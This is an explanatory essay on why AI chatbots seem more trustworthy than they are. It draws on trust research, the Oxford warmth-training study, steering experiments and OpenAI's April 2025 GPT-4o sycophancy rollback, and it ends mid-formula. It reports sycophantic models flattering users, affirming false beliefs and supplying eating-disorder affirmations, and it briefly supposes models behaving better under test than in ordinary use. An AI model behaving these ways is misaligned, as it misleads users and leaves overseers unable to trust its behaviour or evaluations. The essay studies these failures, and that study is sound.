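# How AI systems can appear more trustworthy than they are

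## Trust, trustworthiness and the signs people judge by

The trustworthiness of an AI system is how far it merits trust for a given task, which depends on how accurate and honest it is and whose interests it serves. Its apparent trustworthiness is how trustworthy people judge it to be from what they can see of it, and this can differ from its actual trustworthiness. A chatbot can explain a drug interaction in a calm, friendly, well-organised paragraph whether or not the explanation is correct. Most people who ask about a drug interaction ask because they cannot check the answer themselves, so they rely on cues. A cue is anything visible in a system's behaviour from which people infer that it merits trust, such as a friendly tone, a confident sentence or an admission of doubt.

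Overseers also rely on cues. An overseer is a person, team or automated judge that rates, tests or supervises a model on behalf of others. A user's misjudgement may harm only that user, but when a developer trains the next model on overseers' ratings, their misjudgements carry over into that model.

Most of the useful concepts come from research that long predates chatbots. Engineers studied misplaced trust in machines in cockpits, on ships and in factories, while psychologists and sociologists studied how people decide whom to trust.

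### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people use machines, distinguishes trust from reliance, though the two mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the system's output. Trust tends to produce reliance, but an operator can trust an automatic controller and not have time to switch it on.

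People can also rely on AI systems they say they distrust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study whose participants reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones. They nevertheless changed their own judgements about as much after advice from either, which a questionnaire about trust would not have shown.

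Lee and See's central idea is calibrated trust, which is trust that matches a system's capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust. Their examples include the pilots of an Airbus A320 who left the autopilot in charge while it flew the aircraft into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who followed a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Trust that falls short of capability is distrust, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. The trust gap is the difference between how far people trust or rely on a system and how far its record warrants it.

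Calibration also has a narrower meaning, which is how closely stated or perceived confidence matches how often the answers are right. A model could be well calibrated in this sense, with 70% of the answers it calls 70% likely being right, while its users ignore the percentages and believe nearly everything it tells them.

Lee and See want trust to do more than match capability on average. It should also have resolution, so that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and specificity, so that it attaches to particular functions and moments instead of to the machine as a whole. Chatbots make this hard because the same chatbot answers questions about French grammar and about a rare disease in the same voice. A user who has seen it succeed at grammar may find nothing in the text to suggest that the medical answer is weaker.

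The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who is trustworthy. A convincing false appearance can lead even a careful person to trust in a way that is justified by any ordinary standard but not well-grounded.

### Warmth, competence and humility

When people judge a stranger, they mostly want to know what the stranger intends towards them and whether the stranger can carry it out. Psychologists call these dimensions warmth and competence. In 2002, Susan Fiske and colleagues set out the stereotype content model, which rates social groups on both. A group can rate high on one and low on the other. Americans tended to see elderly people as warm but not very competent, and rich people as competent but cold. For an AI system, warmth is the impression that it means well towards the user,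 and competence is the impression that it can do the task.

People readily make these judgements about machines too. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, review experiments in which people treated computers as social beings. In one, giving a computer a male or female voice was enough to evoke gender stereotypes. How much each dimension affects trust depends on the system. Everett and colleagues report a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust in every category of AI, but less strongly for chatbots and social robots than for general algorithms and self-driving vehicles. Manner could therefore have more influence on trust in systems that talk.

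Warmth can also make someone seem more capable. In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, Masotti imagines a driver whose car has broken down on a deserted road. One stranger offers help with a smile and a concerned voice, and another offers the same help in a monotone. The driver doesn't know how skilled either stranger is with engines, yet Masotti thinks the driver will trust the warmer one and expect more effective help from someone who seems to care. Among people, this inference is often reasonable.

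Humility, the impression that a system knows and admits the limits of what it knows, also affects how people judge its competence and warmth. Suppose an adviser answers eight questions firmly and says she does not know the answers to two others. Her admissions make the firm answers more believable, since they suggest that she is competent enough to tell what she knows from what she is guessing. They also suggest warmth, because someone who only wanted to impress the client, rather than act in good faith, would have bluffed. Apologies can have a similar effect. Masotti cites research in which wrongdoers' apologies won forgiveness when they conveyed guilt, and argues that people read guilt as a commitment to do better.

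Saying "I don't know" is a sign of trustworthiness only if the adviser really doesn't know the answer. An adviser who said it at random would gain the same trust, at least until somebody checked.

### Signs that are costly to fake

The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta described this problem in general terms in "Trust in Signs" (2001). As Beckert explains in *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets*, they start from the fact that nobody can observe honesty or goodwill directly. They call such hidden qualities krypta. They use the term manifesta for what people can observe, such as clothes, accent, body language, what a person says or a company's logo. Anyone deciding whether to trust has to infer the krypta from the manifesta, and a dishonest person has a strong incentive to display the same manifesta as an honest one.

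Their solution comes from the economist Michael Spence, who asked in the 1970s why employers value diplomas. He argued that employers learn something from a diploma only if good workers find it easier to earn than bad workers do. Bacharach and Gambetta apply the same condition to trust. Let *b* be what a person gains by winning trust and *c* what that person must give up to show a given sign. The sign separates the two kinds of people when *c* is less than *b* for the trustworthy and greater than *b* for the untrustworthy. It is useless if showing it isn't worthwhile for trustworthy people, or if it is worthwhile for everyone.

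Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, give the example of a used-car dealer. A dealer with good cars can afford to offer a three-year guarantee, but a dealer who knows the cars are bad cannot, because the claims would use up the profit. A friendly handshake is equally easy for both dealers, so a buyer learns nothing about the car from it.

Beckert doubts that people can interpret signs as rationally as the theory assumes when modern markets produce so many of them, and notes that a dishonest seller may be able to spend more on looking honest than an honest one does. Przepiorka and Diekmann tested a version of the theory in laboratory games in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland. Letting players send a costly signal did not raise the overall level of trust, and under some conditions lowered it. They attribute this to the many players who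 honoured trust against their own interest. Costly signs are useful where failures are common and hard to see, but demanding them can do harm where most people behave well anyway.

Text from a language model often seems more trustworthy than it is, and the signs that make it seem so take very little effort to produce. People usually had to read a good deal before they could write a fluent, orderly page on tax law, so fluency was a fair sign of knowledge. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes the same computation whether the sentence is true or false. Sounding warm or hedging a claim takes only a few extra words. A human expert who says "I may be wrong about this" risks some reputation and perhaps a fee, but the model has neither to lose.

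Users need a sign that is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. If an assistant is right 80% of the time and sounds confident in 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong, a user who hears a confident tone should still put the chance of a right answer at 80%. If the assistant sounded confident in only 30% of its wrong answers, a confident tone would raise that chance to about 92%. A developer could train a model so that its tone tracks its accuracy in this way, and the tone would then be informative even though it is easy to produce. But because a model can just as easily be made to sound confident when it is wrong, users have to take the developer's word that the tone tracks accuracy or test it themselves.

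Wording can affect which software people prefer even when it has no link to accuracy. Lee and See cite research in which people preferred computers whose wording matched their own personality. Dominant users preferred phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred phrases like "Perhaps you should do this".

Liao and Sundar's *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) proposes a model in which users can judge a system's merits only through trustworthiness cues. These cues come from the content the system generates, what its makers disclose about it and how it interacts. Users often interpret them by rules of thumb, so Liao and Sundar ask developers for cues that are warranted, meaning that they correspond to something true about the system, and expensive, meaning that an untrustworthy system would have trouble displaying them.

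### Where a false appearance comes from

Chatbots owe much of their manner to reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model that has learned to continue text writes several answers to the same prompt, and human raters mark the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences and score any answer, then adjusts the chatbot over many rounds so that its answers score highly. Only the raters can check the answers against the facts in this process. Training discourages the errors they catch, but if they miss an error and like the tone, it encourages both. Developers also train models on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code, but requests for advice or explanation seldom have answers that can be checked this way.

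One predictable result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating users when the merits do not support it. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it. Raters like agreement somewhat more than they should, the reward model learns that preference, and training with the reward model passes it on to the chatbot.

A side effect of this kind differs from deliberate design, in which a company gives its product a caring voice or a confident manner to win customers. It also differs from strategic behaviour, in which the model would produce the appearance to serve a goal of its own, for instance by behaving better under test than in ordinary use. The three are easy to confuse because a user may see the same sentence in each case, but they need different remedies. Regulators can forbid a manipulative design, and better raters and reward models can reduce a side effect.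 But better raters may only teach a strategic model what they look for, so overseers need evidence that the model cannot anticipate.

Bacharach and Gambetta wrote about impostors who show a sign in order to deceive. Training an AI system on human approval can produce the same pattern without anyone intending to deceive, because signs that please raters become common whether or not the system has the hidden qualities they suggest.

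### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to describe AI systems as trustworthy or untrustworthy. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out their argument before answering it. An entity is trustworthy, they argue, only if it has the right motives, bears goodwill or keeps moral obligations towards the person who trusts it. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or obligations, so they cannot be trustworthy. On this view they cannot be untrustworthy either, because the concept does not apply to them. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group behind the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense".

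*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) breaks trust into its components and considers whether each applies to AI. A passenger can have confidence in a self-driving car, the car can be competent, and the passenger is vulnerable to what it does. But trust between people also involves the possibility of betrayal and a belief that the other party acts out of goodwill or duty. A car cannot betray anyone or act from either motive, so the passenger can only predict how it will perform, which Ryan counts as reliance rather than trust. Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy draws responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

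Zanotti and colleagues reply that trust in AI is distinct from trust between people, though the two share a core, and that the notion is worth keeping because a word like "reliable" leaves out the ethical side of how people design and use these systems. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that philosophers reserve reliance for things that behave with law-like regularity, which AI assistants often do not. Assistants are opaque and act with some independence, and dealing with them involves the uncertainty that makes trust necessary. They add that users may also trust an assistant indirectly, by trusting its developers, who do have motives. Everett and colleagues leave the conceptual question open, and cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon".

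The objection may well be right that "trust" is the wrong word, but using a different one changes surprisingly little. People still act on what a chatbot tells them, some of it is still false, and they can still accept the false part because of how it sounds. Each claim about overtrust becomes a claim about over-reliance. If anything, the problem with warmth gets worse, because a machine without goodwill can never give evidence of its goodwill, however kindly it writes. A user who wants to know whose interests it serves has to look at the company behind it. Masotti reaches a similar conclusion by considering emotions, and argues that people learned to read compassion and guilt in other people, that chatbots easily reproduce the outward signs, and that the resulting trust is misplaced.

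### Evidence about competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind or Google Research, argue that justified trust in an AI assistant depends on its developer as well as on the assistant itself. A user needs reason to believe that the assistant is competent to do what it is supposed to do and that it is aligned, meaning that it acts in line with the user's values and interests. The user needs reason to believe the same of the developer, since a well-meaning company can build a bad product and a capable one can build a product that serves someone else's interests.

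Their examples show why evidence of one kind is not a substitute for evidence of the other. A medical assistant trained on a forum where laypeople discuss their illnesses may give compelling but unsafe advice, though no one intended it to. A holiday assistant may book efficiently and behave like a trusted friend, yet be designed to steer its user towards hotels and airlines that have paid for this. Testing the holiday assistant for accuracy would not reveal the steering, because every flight exists and every price is correct.

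Very little of the evidence that Manzini and colleagues ask for is available inside a conversation. They look for it in the assistant's design and testing, the developer's own practices, and outside rules and oversight bodies. They concede that even this evidence is a signal of trustworthiness, not proof. It is at least harder to fake, since a careless developer can quickly make its chatbot sound careful but would have more trouble getting it through an independent audit.

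### Counting the wrong answers that people accept

The false acceptance rate, the share of a system's wrong outputs that people accept as right, is a simple way to check whether the system seems more competent than it is. Some papers call it the false positive rate.

Suppose two assistants answer the same 100 questions and each gets 80 right. Assistant A writes plainly, while Assistant B writes in a warmer, more confident tone. Users read the answers without knowing which are correct and decide which to act on.

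| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of 80, that users accept | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong answers, out of 20, that users accept | 6 | 15 |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 75% |
| Share of all answers that users accept | 82% | 93% |

The two assistants would score equally on an accuracy test, but B's users act on 15 wrong answers and A's users act on six. A company that measured how often users took the advice would still prefer B, and the users might too.

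The last row shows the trust gap. Users accept 93% of B's answers although only 80% are right, a gap of 13 percentage points. For A the gap is only two points, but this slightly understates how often users misjudged its answers. They accepted six wrong answers and rejected four right ones, and these errors partly cancel. The false acceptance rate counts the six wrong answers accepted but ignores the right ones rejected, so users who rejected every answer would score a perfect zero while getting no use from the assistant.

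## The Oxford experiment with warmer models

Companies that make a chatbot friendlier usually mean to change only its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether the answers change too. They trained five language models to write more warmly and compared each with its original version on questions with known answers. The warm models made more mistakes, especially when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief.

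The researchers had reason to expect this because people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect relationships, and language models learn from text that people wrote. If warm wording and accommodating content often occur together in that text, training a model to write more warmly may also make what it says more accommodating.

### Training a model to be warm

The training material came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. The researchers removed explicit material and sampled equally from six types of exchange, including factual questions, creative writing, technical help and refusals. This left 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 answers.

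OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote every answer. The researchers instructed it to write a message that could have come from the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with empathy, reassurance, informal language and an inclusive "we", while preserving every factual detail. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes these instructions. The researchers compared a random sample of 50 rewritten answers with the originals to check that GPT-4o had preserved the factual details.

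The researchers then fine-tuned five models, which means they continued each finished model's training on a smaller set of examples so that it learned to imitate them. The models were Llama-8B and Llama-70B from Meta, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B from Alibaba, and GPT-4o. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the examples and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each model after two passes with its original version.

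They scored warmth with an automated measure called SocioT Warmth, which uses GPT-2, a small and old language model, to estimate how likely a text is after different openings:

warmth = log P(text | "My friend said") − log P(text | "The stranger said")

The full measure uses several openings of each kind, with "mentor" and "lover" on the warm side and "examiner" and "dictator" on the cold side. A high score means the text is more typical of close relationships than of distant ones.

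SocioT Warmth alone would be weak evidence that the fine-tuned models were warmer. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, asked people to rate the empathy of single answers from 1 to 5, and used the ratings to rank pairs of answers to the same question. SocioT Warmth agreed with that ranking only 31% of the time, against 78% for GPT-4o as judge. Empathy is not quite the same as warmth, but the result is a reason for caution. Human raters who judged the models' outputs for Ibrahim and colleagues also perceived the fine-tuned models as warmer.

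### How much accuracy fell

The researchers asked each model 500 questions from each of four standard tests, except Disinfo, which has only 125. GPT-4o graded the answers leniently against the known correct ones, accepting an answer if any part of it matched.

| Test | What it covers | Rise in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative | 8.6 |
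| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The warmer models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average, after controlling for differences between tests and models. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so this was a large relative increase, about 60% on average.

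Some of the wrong answers are strange. When asked for the deadliest war that the United States did not take part in, the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War and added that the United States had played a significant role in it. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives another example, in which the models were asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he killed himself in Berlin. The warm version began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and then described declassified documents that supposedly supported the escape.

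The researchers then added a sentence or two to the same questions. In some versions the user was sad, angry or happy. In others the user expressed closeness to the model, admired it, gave it brisk orders, or said that the stakes were high or low. Sadness widened the gap between warm and original models the most, to 11.9 points. Admiration narrowed it to 5.24, while anger, happiness and closeness had no clear effect.

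In other versions of the questions, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Every model did worse on these, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Each model also answered the same questions without the suggestion, so Ibrahim and colleagues could separate answers that were wrong anyway from answers that became wrong to match the user. They estimate that warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

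The paper's abstract reports error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, but none of these averages is near the top of that range. The 2025 version's results for each model show that the larger figures come from particular models in particular conditions. The table gives the rise in errors, averaged over the four tests.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
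|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

The "10 to 30" range roughly describes the worst condition for each model, and GPT-4o stays below 10 even then. For a plain question, with no emotion or opinion attached, 7 points is the better summary. The table also shows that the effect of sadness is less general than the average suggests. The effect is very large in Qwen-32B and both Llama models, but for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small the gap is smaller with a sad user than with a plain question.

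### Four checks on the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks.

They first tested general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The warm and original models scored about the same on both, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did, so warmth training had not simply made the models less capable or removed their safeguards.

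These unchanged scores strengthen the experiment, but they also show that people buying or testing a chatbot could miss the problem. Suppose a company wants a friendlier model for a health app and reruns MMLU and GSM8K before launch. With four of the five models, it would see practically no loss. Its users would notice a kinder assistant, but neither they nor the company would have any sign that it now gets nearly nine more medical questions wrong in every hundred. The trust gap would widen even if users trusted the new version only as much as the old one.

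The researchers are not sure why the loss shows up on some tests but not others. MMLU offers fixed choices and GSM8K requires a calculation, while the four tests in the main experiment ask for free conversational answers, which give a model more opportunity to please the user. A tester could look for the problem directly by asking each question three times, once plainly, once while posing as a sad user and once while suggesting a wrong answer, and comparing the results.

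The researchers next tested whether shorter answers explained the extra errors. The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and a shorter answer has less room for the correct fact. But longer answers had only slightly fewer errors, and after the researchers adjusted for length, the warm models' error rate was still 6.99 percentage points higher.

The most informative check tested whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors. The researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the answers rewritten to be "cold", meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were lower than the warm models' in every condition. This suggests that fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' extra errors.

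Finally, the researchers took the same three models and, without retraining them, asked for warmth in a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Errors tended to rise, but the increase was smaller and less consistent than with training. When the user stated a false belief, accuracy dropped by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B. But the 2025 version shows that Llama-70B was about 4 points more accurate on plain questions with the warm prompt.

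### What the experiment leaves open

All five models date from 2024, and developers have since released several generations of stronger ones. The researchers also point out that commercial developers may use more elaborate training than the study did, and that users may seldom share something personal while asking a factual question. On the other hand, the researchers trained the models on ordinary conversations, while a companion app might train on much more intimate ones.

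The rewriting may also have changed more than tone. A check of 50 answers out of 3,667 could easily miss occasional factual errors. The accuracy of the cold models makes this somewhat less of a concern. According to the 2025 version, GPT-4o produced the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so most facts lost in the first rewriting would also have been missing from the cold answers, yet the cold models remained accurate.

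A harder problem is that the instructions for warmth included "acknowledging and validating" the user's feelings. Validating a feeling differs from validating a belief, but a model trained on thousands of validating answers may not learn the difference. Part of the rise in sycophancy could therefore come from validation, and a model trained to be friendly without validating anything might be less sycophantic, though friendliness and validation may be hard to separate in practice. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed a questionnaire for rating sycophancy, reports a link between sycophancy and empathy, and warns that developers cannot solve the problem by "simply dialing up empathy" if the same qualities produce both.

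Raters in the study judged how warm the answers were, but no one had to decide whether to believe them, so the study did not measure trust. It shows that reliability can fall while warmth, a cue for trust, increases. Other experiments, such as those at Stanford on flattering advice, examine the effect on users.

### Later experiments

Shi and colleagues conclude that "warmth is not the root cause" of the errors. They fine-tuned three small models, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. One version learned from warm rewrites of the answers and another from the original answers. The second version is a control that the Oxford experiment lacked, and it did about as badly as the warm one or worse. The Llama model trained on the original answers lost 14 points on GSM8K and 9 on TruthfulQA, while the warm one gained 2 on GSM8K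 and lost 9 on TruthfulQA. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between the rambling conversations used in training and the short factual questions in the tests.

Their control is good, but it does not overturn the Oxford result. They used about ten times as many conversations as the Oxford experiment, and their training caused general damage that was mostly absent from the Oxford models. Their DeepSeek model lost 27 points on GSM8K without any change of tone, whereas the Oxford models kept their GSM8K scores and the cold versions lost almost nothing on the factual tests. General damage is therefore a poor explanation for the three Oxford models that had cold versions. It remains a possible explanation for the other two, which had no cold versions for comparison. Mistral-Small had the largest loss on plain questions, and Llama-8B was the only model whose MMLU score fell.

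The lack of a neutral control also affects the size of the Oxford effect. Cold training improved Llama-70B by about 7 points on plain questions, so part of the gap between the warm and cold versions comes from the cold version getting better.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues replaced the ShareGPT conversations with 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. This time, training for warmth did little harm to factual accuracy. The Llama model's score fell by one point on GSM8K and did not fall on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can train for warmth and keep most of a model's knowledge.

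Shi and colleagues got a different result when they tested honesty. They used MASK, the benchmark from which the Oxford team took its Disinfo questions, to measure whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says is true. After warm training on the better-matched examples, scores fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. For all three, a version whose tone varied with the task scored higher than the warm one. With only 125 questions, the smaller differences could be noise, and this experiment had no neutral version. Still, the pattern looks more like the Oxford finding than the paper's title suggests.

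The Oxford result for sad users was less well supported. Shi and colleagues surrounded factual questions with sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks and tested two of the base models along with their warm and varied-tone versions. Honesty on MASK rose in all six models, and resistance to sycophancy rose a little. Medical reasoning fell in five of the six, partly because the base Llama sometimes pointed a distressed user to crisis services instead of answering the question. Emotional remarks clearly affect these models, but whether they help or hurt depends on the model and the task.

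A different approach is to give a model a character to play. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 small models on 275 characters, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and used a personality questionnaire to measure how agreeable each character was. Each character answered 4,950 prompts in which a user gave an opinion and invited agreement. In nine models, the more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often, with a correlation of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest of the 13, the more agreeable characters agreed less often.

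Shah and colleagues also found that most of the models were less sycophantic when playing almost any character than as plain assistants. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 on their sycophancy scale with no character and averaged 0.05 with one. The researchers used keyword matching to count how often models agreed with opinions, so their results are weak evidence of how often a model is wrong.

### Warmth and sycophancy inside a model

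Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, have looked for why warmth and sycophancy rise together. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations for examples that show a trait and for examples that do not, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is a direction, *u*. In a method called steering, they replace a layer's activations *x* with *x* + α*u* while the model writes. A positive α usually strengthens the trait, and a negative α weakens it.

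If the directions for two traits overlap, steering a model along one also moves it along the other. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues found such an overlap in Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model (*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, 2026). Steering it away from sycophancy cut its sycophancy score from 85% to 46%, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding the warmth direction at the same time raised warmth only to 30%. When they changed the coordinates so that the two directions no longer overlapped, the same combination raised warmth to 43%. Sycophancy under the combined steering was 51.5% both before and after this change. Steering towards warmth alone did not raise sycophancy, but at 85% it had little room to rise.

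Emotion may be part of the link. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) raised and lowered sycophancy in three open models by steering them along two axes of emotion, one from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from calm to excited. *The geometry of yes*, a set of experiments posted on the forum LessWrong, examines which aspect of pleasant emotions has this effect.

In experiments on Qwen 2.5-32B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, positive emotions raised sycophancy even without approval-seeking, which is an obvious guess at the cause. The models were steered along two directions, one derived from stories about happiness, love and pride and the other from stories about people-pleasing and the need for approval. Both increased sycophancy, and in Qwen the approval-seeking direction raised it from about 20% of answers to about 80%. The two directions overlap heavily, however. After the shared part was removed,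 what remained of the positive-emotion direction still raised sycophancy, but what remained of the approval-seeking direction did not. In Qwen, the latter left sycophancy at about 18%, and the tone stayed warm.

This result does not fit the idea that a model flatters because it wants approval, but it does not provide another explanation. Steering shows that adding a direction changes a model's behaviour, not that the model uses the same direction when it flatters someone in an ordinary conversation. Searches for such directions can also fail. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) looked for a single direction behind giving in to a user's pushback and found no usable one.

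Other work suggests that the traits can be separated. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate directions for flattering praise, for agreeing with a user who is wrong and for agreeing with one who is right, and changing one had little effect on the others. In principle, a developer could keep the compliments and remove the false agreement. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used ready-made directions for characters such as a sceptic and a judge. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, directions of this kind achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built direction gave, and preserved accuracy when the user was right.

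### Whether a model can be both warm and honest

Warmth doesn't have to make advice less accurate. A good doctor can kindly tell a frightened patient that a lump needs a biopsy, and the kindness may help the patient follow the advice. The Oxford training data support the same point. GPT-4o wrote thousands of warm answers with instructions to keep the facts intact. If it mostly succeeded, the fine-tuned models learned to make mistakes from examples that were no less accurate than the originals, so they must have picked up something beyond what the examples contained.

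Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible sources of the trade-off between warmth and accuracy. People often choose between warmth and candour in conversation, and the raters whose preferences shape a chatbot may reward warmth over correctness. Both sources are in the training data, which developers can change. The researchers propose training on examples of warm disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They do not claim that every way of making a model warm will reduce its accuracy by the same amount.

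There is already some evidence that models can be made warmer with less loss of accuracy. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to be warm at all times, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%. When they instructed it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones, it scored higher on TriviaQA than with any other prompt they tried. Fine-tuning with a tone that varied by task more than doubled the rate at which their Llama model resisted sycophancy, though only from 3.7% to 9.6%.

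But a varied tone avoids part of the problem without solving it. Shi and colleagues trained their models to be direct about mathematics, firm with users who wanted agreement and warm with users who wanted emotional support. That works when each request calls for only one of these tones. Someone who has just had bad news and is wrong about the dose of a medicine needs sympathy and correction in the same answer, and the warm Qwen-32B did worst in this situation. A developer who claims to have solved the problem should be able to show that raters find the model warmer and that it makes no more errors with sad and mistaken users than a version trained on the same conversations in a neutral tone.

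## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered and agreed with people so freely that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI had accidentally produced a side effect similar to those the Oxford researchers measured in the laboratory when they deliberately made models warmer. The company then published two accounts of what had gone wrong, which remain the main evidence about the incident.

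### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI started rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model not only complimented users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

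Staff spent the weekend watching how people used the model, and by Sunday they saw that it was not behaving as they had intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the relative weights of these signals shape the finished model. One of the changes added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably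 made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The company did not report testing the combined update without the thumbs signal to see how much sycophancy remained, and nobody outside the company could run that test. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said more generally that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

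### What OpenAI saw before launch

| Check | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new model | The users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers, who talk to each model before launch | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy |
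| Safety tests | These looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users |
| Launch test for sycophancy | None existed |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just used the same kind of ratings to train the update. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the answers had improved. The overseers who approved the launch had far more information than any user, but they made the same mistake as users because they took users' approval as a sign of quality.

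OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged it. But OpenAI had not yet made its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, part of the launch process. It released the update because the quantitative results were favourable, despite a few testers' unease. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and concluded that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other tests.

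Users liked the model in the A/B test but complained about it within days of the launch. One possible reason is that people rate single answers, and a compliment is pleasant once but less so when the model keeps repeating it. Users who see a screenshot of the model giving the same praise to a stranger's terrible idea will also start to doubt the compliments they received. This would fit OpenAI's admission that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Many users may also have gone on liking the model, since an average rating can rise while a minority is appalled.

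### How training multiplies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. They start from a standard objective of RLHF, which is to earn as much reward as possible without moving too far from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

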